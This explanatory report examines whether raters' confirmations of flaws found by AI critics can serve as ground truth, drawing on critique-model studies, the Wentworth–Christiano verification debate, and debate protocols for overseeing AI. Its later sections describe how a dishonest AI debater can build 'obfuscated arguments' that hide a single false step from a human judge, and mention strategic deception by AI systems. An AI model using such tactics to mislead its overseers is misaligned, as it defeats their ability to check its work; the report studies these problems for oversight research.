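# Whether recognizing flaws humans could not find makes valid ground truth

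## What is at issue when people grade an AI's criticism?

People increasingly ask language models to find flaws in work as well as to produce it. This report calls the work under review the answer, whether it is a summary, a program, a proof or a paper. The model that looks for flaws in the answer is the critic, and its written claims that the answer contains particular flaws are its critique. A person, called the rater, then decides whether the critique is right. Judging critiques, or judging whoever grades them, is called meta-evaluation. Developers use raters' verdicts to compare critics and to train better ones. When used this way, the verdicts serve as ground truth, the record of what is actually right or wrong against which judgements and models are scored.

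The difficulty starts when a critic reports a flaw that the rater would not have found. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an OpenAI study of topic-based summaries, which cover one aspect of a text instead of the whole, includes a small example. One question asked for the duties of Azerbaijan's Prosecutor's Office and its Ministry of Internal Affairs. A writer composed an honest summary, then a misleading one that differed in a single phrase. The honest version mentioned preventing criminal offences "by the police service and ministry staff". The misleading version changed this to "by the judges and ministry staff", although the source passage gave the ministry no jurisdiction over judges. This is a planted flaw, one that somebody puts into an answer on purpose so that it is known beforehand.

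One rater read the misleading summary without help, complained that it left out other duties of both bodies, and gave it 5 out of 7, but never mentioned the judges. A second rater saw the same summary with a model's critiques, including one that the ministry was not responsible for preventing offences by judges and ministry staff. This rater adopted that critique, marked the problem as a major accuracy error, and also gave the summary 5 out of 7.

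Nobody can know whether the second rater would have spotted the judges without help. But the verdict can at least be checked against the note the writer made when planting the flaw, which isn't possible with ordinary answers because they have no such note.

### Why there is usually no answer key

Having careful people list an answer's flaws before any critic sees it is only a partial remedy, because in practice the lists are incomplete. Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues (2024) tried this in *STORYSUMM* with 96 summaries of amateur short stories, most of the stories less than a page long. Three freelancers checked every summary sentence by sentence and agreed almost perfectly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). By their labels, 63.5% of the summaries were faithful to the story. The researchers then added two more sets of labels, one from three of themselves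 and one from raters who had first read possible errors suggested by the language model GPT-4. After they merged the three sets and threw out the mistaken objections, only 37.5% of the summaries still counted as faithful.

So the freelancers had agreed largely because they overlooked the same things. One summary described a man who dreams of finding love on Valentine's Day, but in the story he is luring a woman to her death so that he can eat her heart. Subbiah and colleagues write that such errors are obvious "only once pointed out". The share of summaries judged faithful also depended on who checked them. On a simpler yes-or-no version of the task, workers from the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk judged 97% of the summaries faithful, freelancers from Upwork 64%, and the researchers 45%. The improved key also relied partly on AI criticism. Of the 60 summaries it marked as unfaithful,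 six were marked that way only because of the raters who had read GPT-4's suggestions.

Even skilled people with plenty of time miss flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors with a median of five years' Python experience to review code. The contractors could run the code and look things up, and they typically spent about fifty minutes on each example. They still missed bugs, partly because they wrote short reviews and partly because they did not know the software libraries involved. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) reports that the slowest part of checking a summary is locating the relevant evidence in the source document.

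Experts also disagree. In *STORYSUMM*, three researchers at first gave the same label to only 46% of the summaries, and the whole process, including the discussions that settled their differences, took about ten hours. Some projects reach agreement by adopting a convention. In *NewsBench* (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI-written news answers, fact-checkers call a claim false only if clear evidence contradicts it and true otherwise, even where informed people legitimately differ. This rule is a sensible way to get consistent labels, but it means that some claims marked true in the answer key are disputed.

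The disagreement persists when experts judge single criticisms instead of whole answers. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists spend 469 hours on 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. For 908 of the judgements, a second scientist rated the same criticism. The two agreed on whether it was correct 85.8% of the time, but both accepted most criticisms, and two people who each accept nearly nine in ten would agree on about 80% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.28. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which suits lopsided data better and was 0.82. The scientists agreed far more about which criticisms were acceptable than about which were wrong. If the paired scientists were about equally strict, these figures imply that when one rejected a criticism, the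 other also rejected it only a little over a third of the time.

Checking a proof can also take years. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unnamed internal model, and people may need years to validate them, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics, remains unpublished while a committee of five physicists checks that it is correct. The problem is older than AI. The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* reports that after years of review, the referees of Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of spheres, could not certify it as a whole.

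Software that checks formal proofs does supply ground truth for whatever was formalised, but that may not include the argument people read. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the machine-checked proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result differs from the argument in the written paper. The software therefore can't settle whether a critic's objection to a step in the paper is correct.

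### What a partial key does to a critic's score

With a complete key, two numbers would describe a critic well. Precision is the share of its claimed flaws that are real, and recall is the share of the answer's real flaws that it reports. A list of human critiques is a common substitute for the key. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) counts the critic's points that match the human list, then divides that count by the number of points the critic made to get precision, and by the length of the list to get recall.

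Suppose people have listed four flaws in a program, and a critic makes five claims, three of which match the list. Graded against the list, the critic has a precision of 3/5 and a recall of 3/4. Now suppose the two unmatched claims are real bugs that the people overlooked, and the program has no bugs beyond these six. The critic's true precision is then 5/5 and its true recall is 5/6, so grading against the list penalized it for its two most useful claims.

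Planting known errors in papers makes it possible to measure an AI reviewer's recall, the share of those errors it reports. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and counted how many each AI reviewer reported. The best system made 512 comments and caught 71 of the planted errors, a recall of 71%. Litvak concludes that precision still can't be measured, because the papers also had problems that nobody had catalogued, so a comment that matched no planted error might be a false alarm or a discovery. The recall figure also holds only for errors of the planted kind, and nobody knows how closely those resemble the errors real authors make.

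When a critic claims a flaw that is not on the list of known flaws, a rater has to judge whether it is real. A confirmed flaw is one that a rater accepts as real after a critique has pointed it out. A false acceptance is when the rater accepts a claimed flaw that is not real. Without another answer key, nobody can tell from the record which of the two occurred.

### What a "yes" might establish

A rater who agrees that a critic has found a flaw may seem to settle three questions: whether the flaw is real (the claim level), whether the answer is bad (the answer level) and whether the critic is good (the critic level). The rater's verdict bears most directly on the first question, and it can be right at one level and worthless at the others.

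At the claim level, the Azerbaijan verdict is right, since the critique identifies the flaw the writer planted, though not exactly. The critique denied that the ministry prevents offences by judges *and ministry staff*, while the writer had changed only the part about judges. The rater accepted the gist. Other verdicts are wrong. In one *STORYSUMM* case, a summary called a character the victim of a curse, and GPT-4 listed this as an error. Raters agreed because the story says that the curse fell on the character's father, but they overlooked the character's own statement that the same woman "cursed me to this life". Saunders and colleagues write that, without further evidence, they could not tell a valid critique of a poor answer from a misleading critique of a good one. They therefore had the writers of the misleading summaries record the intended flaws and judge whether the other critiques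 were valid.

To grade a whole answer, a rater must know whether a claimed flaw is real, how much it matters, and what else is wrong. The person who planted the error about the judges rated it minor, while the rater who confirmed it called it major. Yet that rater gave the same overall score as the rater who had missed it. They were two different people, so the equal scores do not prove that the error made no difference, but they do show that one confirmed flaw may be a poor guide to the overall rating. The misleading summary may also have had another flaw. A rater of the *honest* summary objected that the source never lists "protecting ordinary citizens" among the duties of the Prosecutor's Office. The misleading summary contains the same words, and neither of its raters objected.

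Kim and colleagues designed their study around this gap between claim and answer. Their scientists first judged whether a criticism was correct, and only then whether it was significant. Paired scientists agreed only 59.9% of the time on significance, which they graded on a three-level scale. Verdicts on whole papers are even less consistent. They cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which one committee rejected about half of the papers that another accepted.

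Judging a critic requires looking at everything it said and what it left out. McAleese and colleagues compare two critiques of the same buggy program, one that correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, and another that raises two minor quibbles and makes no false claims. Which is better depends on what the critique is for, so their contractors scored several properties separately, including whether a critique caught a bug specified in advance, whether it omitted any clear and severe problem, and whether it invented any problems. Longer critiques tended to miss fewer problems but invent more. In the Azerbaijan case, the second rater could draw on up to eight critiques and used one. This does not measure the critic's precision, because a rater may skip a valid point, and it does not measure recall either.

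A critique can be correct without showing that the answer is bad or that the critic is good. Another summary in the data from Saunders and colleagues explained why Mike Pompeo, then US Secretary of State, had called for a more limited view of global human rights. It described property rights and religious freedom as "foremost principals". The critic produced five distinct critiques, all about the word "principals". Three said that it should be "principles", and a rater marked them as helpful. The other two proposed adding an "l" or an "a", and the rater rejected those. The helpful ratings are clearly right at the claim level, because the word is misspelled. At the answer level, the misspelling is no reason to call the summary a bad account of Pompeo's position. At the critic level, the ratings don't show that the critic is good, since it used five attempts on one spelling mistake, got two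 of the corrections wrong, and said nothing about human rights.

People can check a spelling without being shown the error. In harder cases, like that of the judges, a reader can go through the whole answer, see nothing wrong, and then agree at once when a critique points out the phrase. Saunders and colleagues start from the premise that verifying a bug is easier than finding one, and on that premise, agreeing only after seeing the critique doesn't make the verdict less reliable. But a critique that points a rater to the right phrase may also supply the rater's reason for objecting to it, as it did with the curse. The question is whether a verdict that depends on being shown the flaw can count as ground truth, and if so, whether it does for the claim alone or also for the answer and the critic.

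## Why might someone confirm a flaw they could never have found?

A program is correct if it works on every input, and a proof is sound if every step follows, so a single failure is enough to show that either is flawed. Finding that failure may require checking every input or step, but someone who already knows where it is can check it directly.

Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, exactly one of them is wrong, and a reader needs five minutes to check each step. Checking all of them takes about 83 hours, and a reader who goes in order and stops at the error needs about half that on average. If a critic says the error is in step 614, the reader can check that claim in five minutes.

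The critic has to give the rater a witness in the mathematical sense, which is a piece of evidence, such as a failing test or a counterexample, that lets the rater check a flaw without judging the whole answer. The rater can inspect this evidence directly, so they don't have to decide whether to believe the critic.

Even with enough time, a rater may never think of the input that triggers a flaw. Saunders and colleagues imagine a common security vulnerability that nobody has discovered. People who label programs as safe or vulnerable would overlook it every time, so a model trained on those labels would not learn to avoid it. But a model trained to predict which critiques people will accept might recognize that a person could verify the vulnerability, and a critic might then point it out. Saunders and colleagues call this discussion highly speculative and add that a model might be unable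 to explain some vulnerabilities to people.

### The comparison with NP

Computer scientists have a formal version of this asymmetry. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP.

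The best-known NP problem is 3-SAT, and Saunders and colleagues used it as one of their test tasks. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each of which joins up to three variables, or their negations, with "or". To satisfy the formula, an assignment of true and false to the variables must make every clause true. In one example the formula has nine variables, *a* to *i*, and the answer sets *b*, *d*, *g* and *i* to true and the rest to false. The critique names one clause that this leaves unsatisfied:

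¬*g* ∨ *f* ∨ *a*

The rater first finds the clause in the formula, to check that the critic didn't invent it, and then looks up three values. The variable *g* is true, so ¬*g* is false, and *f* and *a* are also false. The clause is therefore false and the answer is wrong. The rater can ignore the other six variables and all the other clauses.

The critique saves only a modest search here, since a patient rater would have found the bad clause alone by going down the list. It saves far more searching if the answer is instead that *no* assignment satisfies the formula. A critic can refute that by writing down an assignment that does. With nine variables there are 2⁹ = 512 candidates, and with 100 variables there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰. There are faster methods than trying them all, but no known method runs in polynomial time. Checking the critic's assignment still takes one pass through the clauses.

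A flaw can be easier to check than to find, but this does not make it easier to confirm that there is no flaw. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a route through 24,978 places in Sweden that Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the data could add up its length, 855,597 units. If it had not been the shortest route, a critic could have proved that by showing a shorter one. Researchers needed until May 2004, and the equivalent of about 85 years of processing on one computer, to prove that no shorter route existed.

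The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check also has an efficient method for finding them. It was still open in early December 2026, although AI models had settled several related problems by then. In October an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) for *n* variables, which still grows faster than any polynomial. On November 23 OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that does not settle the original question. Aaronson responded that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*.

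The case for trusting raters doesn't depend much on whether P equals NP. If it does, a polynomial-time search exists, but it might be too slow in practice, and it would be little use to a person with an hour to read a program. If P does not equal NP, some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve in the worst case. But a rater needs the flaws in ordinary summaries and programs to have short witnesses, and this result would not show that they do.

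### A file path that should not open

An example from McAleese and colleagues shows how this works in everyday programming. The task was to write a Python function that takes a file path and returns the file, but refuses access to anything outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution converts the path to an absolute one, written out in full from the top of the file system, and raises an error if the result doesn't start with "/safedir". This looks reasonable, since "/safedir/report.txt" passes the check and "/etc/passwd" fails it.

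CriticGPT, the bug-finding model that McAleese and colleagues trained, objected that the check was insecure because users could get around it with symlinks, which are file system entries that redirect to another location, or "by naming directories similarly". The comment gave no example path, but a rater can use the hint to make one up, such as "/safedir_private/keys". This path is already absolute, so the conversion doesn't change it. Its first eight characters are "/safedir", so it passes the check and the function raises no error. But "/safedir_private" is a separate directory beside "/safedir", and the task did not allow files there.

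The rater can confirm all this by hand, or by running the function, without trusting CriticGPT. The rule about "/safedir" comes from the task, and Python determines what the function does, so the path would get through no matter who wrote the comment. If the function had rejected the path, the rater would have had a good reason to doubt the objection.

The test with "/safedir_private/keys" confirms only part of the comment. To check the claim about symlinks, the rater has to put a symlink inside "/safedir" that points to a file elsewhere, and then request the symlink. The program allows this request too, because the Python function that makes the path absolute does not follow symlinks. CriticGPT also suggested fixing the program with `commonpath`, which compares paths directory by directory, or with some more robust method. With `commonpath`, the program would reject "/safedir_private/keys",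 because that path and "/safedir" share only the root directory. But it would still allow the symlink unless the programmer also changed how the path is made absolute. A rater who accepted the whole comment after confirming only the first path would not have checked the suggested fix.

### Who relies on the asymmetry

Developers already rely on a version of this idea when they train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce outputs that score well. The method uses the fact that people can usually judge an output faster than they can write a good one. Saunders and colleagues go further, calling it a key assumption that evaluating a critic's help is simpler than evaluating the original answer. To explain the benefit, they compare a person to a computer limited to polynomial time and a model to one without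 that limit.

In the analogy, a model that imitates people can solve only problems in P, because people must solve a problem before they can demonstrate the solution. A model that people rate can reach NP, because people need only check its solutions. Critics raise the limit again. Let *R*(*q*, *a*, *c*) mean that the rater accepts critique *c* of answer *a* to question *q*. The aim is then to find an answer that no critique can bring down:

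∃*a* ∀*c* ¬*R*(*q*, *a*, *c*)

One model searches for an answer and another searches for critiques of it, while a human rater supplies only *R*, the verdict on whether a critique is valid. The search will discard good answers if the rater accepts false critiques, and keep bad answers if the rater rejects true ones. The scheme therefore depends on the rater's verdict, and the reliability of that verdict is in question.

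Jan Leike, a co-author of both OpenAI studies, summarized the assumption as "evaluation is easier than generation". In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike calls it a very general principle. For example, spectators can tell who is winning a match they could never have played in, and shoppers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Leike's most detailed example is peer review at NeurIPS. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more and reviewing it takes about 12 hours in total, yet two committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept it.

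That figure is less impressive than it looks. Kim and colleagues reported that one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. If both committees were equally strict, the two figures imply that each accepted about 23% of papers. Two committees each accepting 23% at random would agree about 65% of the time. The reviewers did better than chance, but not by much, and their agreement doesn't prove they were right.

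Peer review tests a harder task, because the reviewers had to judge whole papers and find the flaws themselves. A rater who is given a critique has a narrower job. Leike (2023), in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, describes someone who says that a program may have a bug, names an input that triggers it, and points to the line where the code departs from what the programmer intended. Checking this is much easier than finding the bug. Leike hopes to supervise AI systems that do alignment research in the same way, by discarding any work with flaws that people could confirm once a critic had pointed them out. Leike allows for exceptions, such as cryptography, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth denies that the principle holds in general.

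Whether people can confirm flaws they could not have found may depend on the kind of work. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) builds a benchmark on the idea that they can. It calls a domain witness-admitting if its incorrect answers have witnesses. A witness is an object that certifies an error and that a person can verify using only a local excerpt of the answer. There may be no one available who can certify a 50-page proof, but many people could tell whether one step follows from the step before. The paper's other examples include failing tests, violated invariants (conditions that a program should always maintain) and internal contradictions.

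Some domains lack this structure. Marro and colleagues mention subjective evaluation, and also claims that something exists when the answer gives no example of it. A single counterexample refutes "every number of this kind is even", but to refute "some number of this kind is odd" a critic has to show that all of them are even. A critic may still find a bad step in the argument for such a claim, but the claim might be true even if the argument fails.

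Where witnesses exist, Marro and colleagues derive a strong guarantee that if the verifier upholds a witness, the answer is incorrect. The guarantee depends on their requirement that the verifier never uphold an invalid witness. That requirement is reasonable in a definition, but it does not establish how often real people meet it.

### The novice and the astronomer

A related puzzle in philosophy is how people without expertise can judge those who claim to have it. John Hardwig held that a layperson's reliance on an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, disputes this, partly because some expert claims become checkable.

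Suppose an astronomer predicts a solar eclipse at a certain place many years from now. Most people today could only guess whether the prediction is true, and Goldman calls such a statement esoteric. When the day comes, anyone in the right place can see whether the sun goes dark. The statement is then exoteric, meaning that ordinary people can tell whether it is true, even though they have learned no more astronomy. A witness makes a flaw checkable for a rater in a similar way. A rater who tries "/safedir_private/keys" can see that the path gets through without having become a security expert.

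Goldman also uses the eclipse example to explain how a novice can have reason to believe claims they can't check. An astronomer who is repeatedly right about eclipses builds up a track record, which gives the novice some reason to believe the astronomer's other claims. This inference is weaker than checking an eclipse prediction directly. Similarly, a rater has some reason to trust a critic that has found twenty confirmed bugs, but the critic's next claim may be of a different kind, and a rater who accepts it because of the previous twenty has not verified it.

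In another of Goldman's examples, a driver sits in a parked car with closed eyes and hears someone nearby describe the passing traffic. If the driver finds out that the speaker is blindfolded, the driver no longer has any reason to believe the descriptions. But a driver with open eyes can watch the traffic directly, so it hardly matters what the speaker can see.

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, doubts that novices can apply Goldman's criteria reliably unless they already have some expertise. One criterion is which expert argues better and rebuts the other's points. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to look better than an expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater. This is a serious problem for a rater who accepts a critique because it is fluent and confident, but much less so for one who runs a test, since fluency cannot change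 the result. Levy concedes that choosing between competing answers arguably takes less expertise than answering from scratch.

### When a "yes" is more than deference

Two raters can accept the same correct critique for different reasons. One may see the flaw in the evidence, while the other accepts the critique because the critic sounded convincing. Their verdicts look identical in the data, but only the first rater knows the flaw is real.

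A rater can know this only if the witness is complete. In the file-path case, a complete witness includes an input, what the program does with it, and the requirement that this violates. The mistaken objection about the curse in *STORYSUMM* lacked a complete witness, because the raters relied on one passage and the line that refuted the objection was elsewhere in the story. The definition by Marro and colleagues limits how much of the *answer* a rater has to read, but when the answer is a summary, the missing evidence may be anywhere in the source. If a critic says that the source never mentions something, no single passage can prove it, so the rater has to search the whole source.

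Some critiques contain no witness. In another test task from Saunders and colleagues, a model answers multiple-choice questions about a passage, one of which asks how many tips the writer gives. The model chose three, and the critique says only that the answer should be A, which is two. The rater then knows which question to recheck, but to confirm the flaw they must read the passage and count the tips, just like someone answering for the first time. A better critique would quote the two tips and identify what the model miscounted as a third.

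The rater must also have the skill and time to do the check. A person who doesn't know that "/safedir" and "/safedir_private" are separate directories can run the test and still not understand what it shows. McAleese and colleagues warn that contractors may struggle to validate critiques that make obscure claims. Leike acknowledges that proving a bug may take a complicated test case, and that the rater might then need a second AI assistant to look for mistakes in the test. Marro and colleagues give their verifier a fixed budget for each witness and three possible verdicts: upheld, rejected and unresolved. The unresolved verdict matters in practice because a rater who can only say yes or no can't record that the check was too hard or that time ran out.

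The rater must also be able to complete the check without relying on the critic's word for any part of it. The critic can suggest where to look, but the facts have to come from the answer, the task, the documentation or a run of the program. If a comment reports that a library function crashes on an empty list, the rater should look it up or try it. One way to test a verdict is to imagine that the same comment came from a source known to be unreliable. If the rater could still confirm the flaw in the same way, the verdict rests on the evidence. If not, the verdict rests partly on the critic's claims, and anyone who uses it to grade the critic is partly using those claims as proof of their own accuracy.

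## When is checking a reported flaw no easier than finding it?

John Wentworth objects to the principle that verification is easier than generation. NP, by definition, includes only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. In Wentworth's view, pointing out that NP problems are easier to check than to solve therefore supports only the weaker claim that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy.

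Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem, which asks whether a program eventually stops. It is easy to write a program that halts, such as a single line that prints "hello". But no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it halts. Even a short program can be hard to check, such as one that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. That program halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false, so anyone checking whether it halts has to settle the conjecture.

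Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training from human feedback, replied that most people's intuition comes from ordinary work. Like Leike, Christiano cited reviewing papers, and added that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. People who delegate can also refuse cases that are hard to check. If someone asks for a pile of sand over six inches tall and gets one of 6.0000001 inches, they need precise instruments to check it, but they can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, they can send back a program that does not obviously halt.

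Wentworth answered that the main difficulty is adversaries. A verifier must handle every possible input, while an adversary can search for one that fools it. Wentworth added that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a piece of software is secure. Christiano accepted the point about arbitrary software, because an attacker can hide a weakness in one place while the defender must inspect everything. But Christiano argued that people can usually confirm a security hole quite easily once a critic has correctly described it. Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that people would struggle to verify even after someone had pointed it out.

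Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice such counterexamples even if they were common, so the lack of known ones proves little. Christiano thought the question was more testable than Wentworth suggested. Researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten, or a hundred hours to verify. In software, a critic whose reasoning nobody can follow can still demonstrate a vulnerability by attacking the system. Christiano had also looked at entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which people write innocent-looking programs that do something malicious, and found that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

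In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth extended the argument to household goods, saying that a close look shows most of them to be bad in ways the buyer never noticed. A commenter whom others call Mark objected that Wentworth was moving from the safe claim that some properties are hard to verify to the bold claim that most important properties are. Wentworth replied that one hard-to-verify property is enough if survival depends on it, and suggested as examples whether an AI system strategically deceives people or whether it builds another AI. Mark answered that strategic deception covers many features, and that people can learn something about the system by verifying some of them. Another commenter pointed out that "verification is easier than generation" is a different claim from "verification is easy".

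Most of this dispute concerns whole answers. A rater who cannot verify one property of a system may be unable to certify it as safe, but can still confirm a defect elsewhere in it. Wentworth's household examples even support the case for critics. In one, a badly placed desk, chair and screen give someone a sore neck. The person doesn't notice the awkward angle, but could check it at once if someone mentioned it.

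Two parts of the objection still apply to single reported flaws. First, a record of confirmed flaws contains only those that raters managed to confirm, so it can make confirmation look easier than it is. Second, checking a flaw can be easier than finding it and still be too hard for the rater. If a flaw takes 10,000 hours to find and 100 hours to check, a rater with one hour cannot check it. In theory, checking never has to be harder than finding, because the checker can ignore the critique and search alone, but that only helps a rater who is as capable as the critic.

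A reported flaw can also be an instance of the halting problem. Suppose the task requires a program that always finishes, and a critic reports that it runs forever on a certain input. If the rater runs it for an hour and it is still going, that shows only that it hasn't finished yet. The critic has to give a reason the rater can check, for example that the program returns to exactly the same state every three steps. If the task had instead set a limit of ten seconds, the rater could check the report by timing the program.

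### An error that nobody can locate

An error in a 1,000-step proof takes minutes to check if the critic can name the step. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which nobody can name the faulty step. It reports tests of debate, a method in which two debaters defend different answers and a human judge decides between them, usually after the debaters have narrowed the dispute to a small claim. On physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument containing a fatal error that the honest debater could not find, despite knowing that the conclusion was false.

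Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic. To defend a false claim *F*, the debater picks a statement *A* that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts two things:

*A*, and *A* ⇒ *F*

The second assertion, *A* ⇒ *F*, means "if *A*, then *F*", and it is false only when *A* is true and *F* is false. Since *F* is false, exactly one of the two assertions is false, and which one depends on whether *A* is true. The debater then defends each in the same way. To support *A*, for instance, the debater picks another uncertain statement *B* and asserts *B* ⇒ *A* and (*B* ⇒ *A*) ⇒ *A*. Once both original assertions have been defended, there are four new ones, and still exactly one is false. Each round doubles the number, so ten rounds produce 1,024 assertions, only one of which is false. A rater who checks 20 at random has about a 2% chance of checking the false one.

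A critic can truthfully report that an obfuscated argument contains an error somewhere, but a dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that is sound. A rater who checks individual steps may not be able to tell the two arguments apart, because nearly every step in the obfuscated argument is right too. In the physics debates, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about single steps to favor the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable to expect.

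Separate evidence can sometimes show that a conclusion is false without showing where the error is. RSA-2048 is a huge number that is the product of two primes. A dishonest debater can argue that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*, so it has none at all. The opponent would need to know where the factors lie to say which half is wrong. But a standard primality test shows that the number is composite without finding any factor. A rater who can run the test should mark "the conclusion is false" as confirmed and "the error is in the first half" as "cannot tell". Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would defeat debate in practice, partly because the honest debater could explain why factoring is so much harder than testing. They found no such clue in the physics arguments.

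If a critic says only that "there is an error somewhere", a rater without separate evidence should answer "cannot tell". Rejecting the claim would require knowing that every step is right. If the form allows only yes or no, answering "no" could record a true warning as a false alarm, while answering "yes" would reward a comment that a critic could make about any long argument.

### Letting the critic express doubt

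*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the error. A prover splits a claim into subclaims. An estimator replaces the critic and gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge directly. If the prover is right about the direction, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error, and the possible reward grows each round.

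Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can express this uncertainty by giving each a 90% chance of being true. The prover can't point to the false one and will probably pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats this in the next round, the estimate there is off by at most one point. So the prover gains very little from an argument whose error neither side can locate.

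This works only under certain assumptions. An honest prover must know the right answer to every subclaim and must have a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not hang on small errors. In the corrected definition, from a July 2026 revision that repaired a mistake in the main theorem, an argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if the following holds whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most *ε*:

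P(the conclusion changes) ≤ *ρ* · *ε*

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective, where the conclusion follows the majority. Overturning it would require flipping a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the favorable ones, which gives *ρ* = 4. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) contrast a two-thirds majority with a claim that rests on 50 of 99 papers, where one bad paper reverses the result. If the conclusion is false in the two-thirds case, at least a quarter of the supposedly favorable papers are bad, and ten random checks of those papers in a large literature will find at least one about 94% of the time. In the 50-of-99 case, there may be only one bad paper among the 50, and ten checks will find it 20% of the time.

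The prover and estimator also need similar abilities. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), a shorter account of the scheme, Irving says that the estimator must in some sense know what the prover knows, and accepts that systematic bias in human judgement could break the method. Barnes replies in the same discussion that the scheme does not solve the original examples. The stability requirement rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that an honest prover whose only arguments are unstable will lose, because the protocol cannot separate true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest that future protocols might require machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims and keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

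The guarantee against a dishonest prover holds on average over many questions, which further limits its use for ground truth. It can justify a training method, but it doesn't certify the verdict on a particular flaw. Li and colleagues designed a successor whose guarantee covers each individual question, though only for the same class of stable problems. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that it can only query.

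In their version, the critic may either dispute a subclaim or show that the whole argument is too sensitive to small errors. Raters could also use the second option. It may be impossible to check the claim that one of 50 papers is wrong, but a rater can check the claim that the conclusion fails if any one of them is wrong by counting the papers it depends on. This is a weaker criticism. It may be what the reader of a literature review needs to know, but it is not very informative about a mathematical proof, since nearly every proof depends on all its steps.

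### A check that needs knowledge the rater lacks

In other cases, the critic can point to the exact location of a supposed flaw, but the rater still can't judge whether it is one. Wentworth gives the example of a paper claiming that FoxO, a family of proteins, mediates the inflammatory response during a type of skull surgery. A reader can look for clumsily invented data or signs of p-hacking, which means running many analyses and reporting those that happen to be significant. But the paper alone doesn't contain enough information to tell reliably whether the result is right.

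Suppose a critic objects that the antibody the researchers used to detect FoxO also binds to a related protein. The rater may be able to confirm the binding from the supplier's data sheet. But whether it ruins the experiment depends on how much of the related protein the tissue contains and which controls the researchers ran, and an outsider won't know how much of that protein would invalidate the result.

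Barnes and Christiano expect this situation to be common. They write that experts are often justified in being 90% confident of a claim even when they can't, in reasonable time, give an argument that a layperson could verify step by step. Experts use concepts that the layperson lacks, and they may trust those concepts because of long experience rather than any argument. A critic model may have learned from data in a similar way, in which case it can't supply the missing witness even if it is honest and correct.

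The rater then has to decide whether to trust the report, and the available cues are poor. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating chatbot answers relied on surface features such as length and the number of references, and merged separate criteria into a few intuitive overall judgements. In one case, all the evaluators gave the same score to an answer about whether any law forbids AI in public schools, but for different reasons. Argument quality is also an unreliable cue. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that models were most persuasive when defending their own beliefs, but could write more elaborate and higher-quality arguments when arguing against those beliefs.

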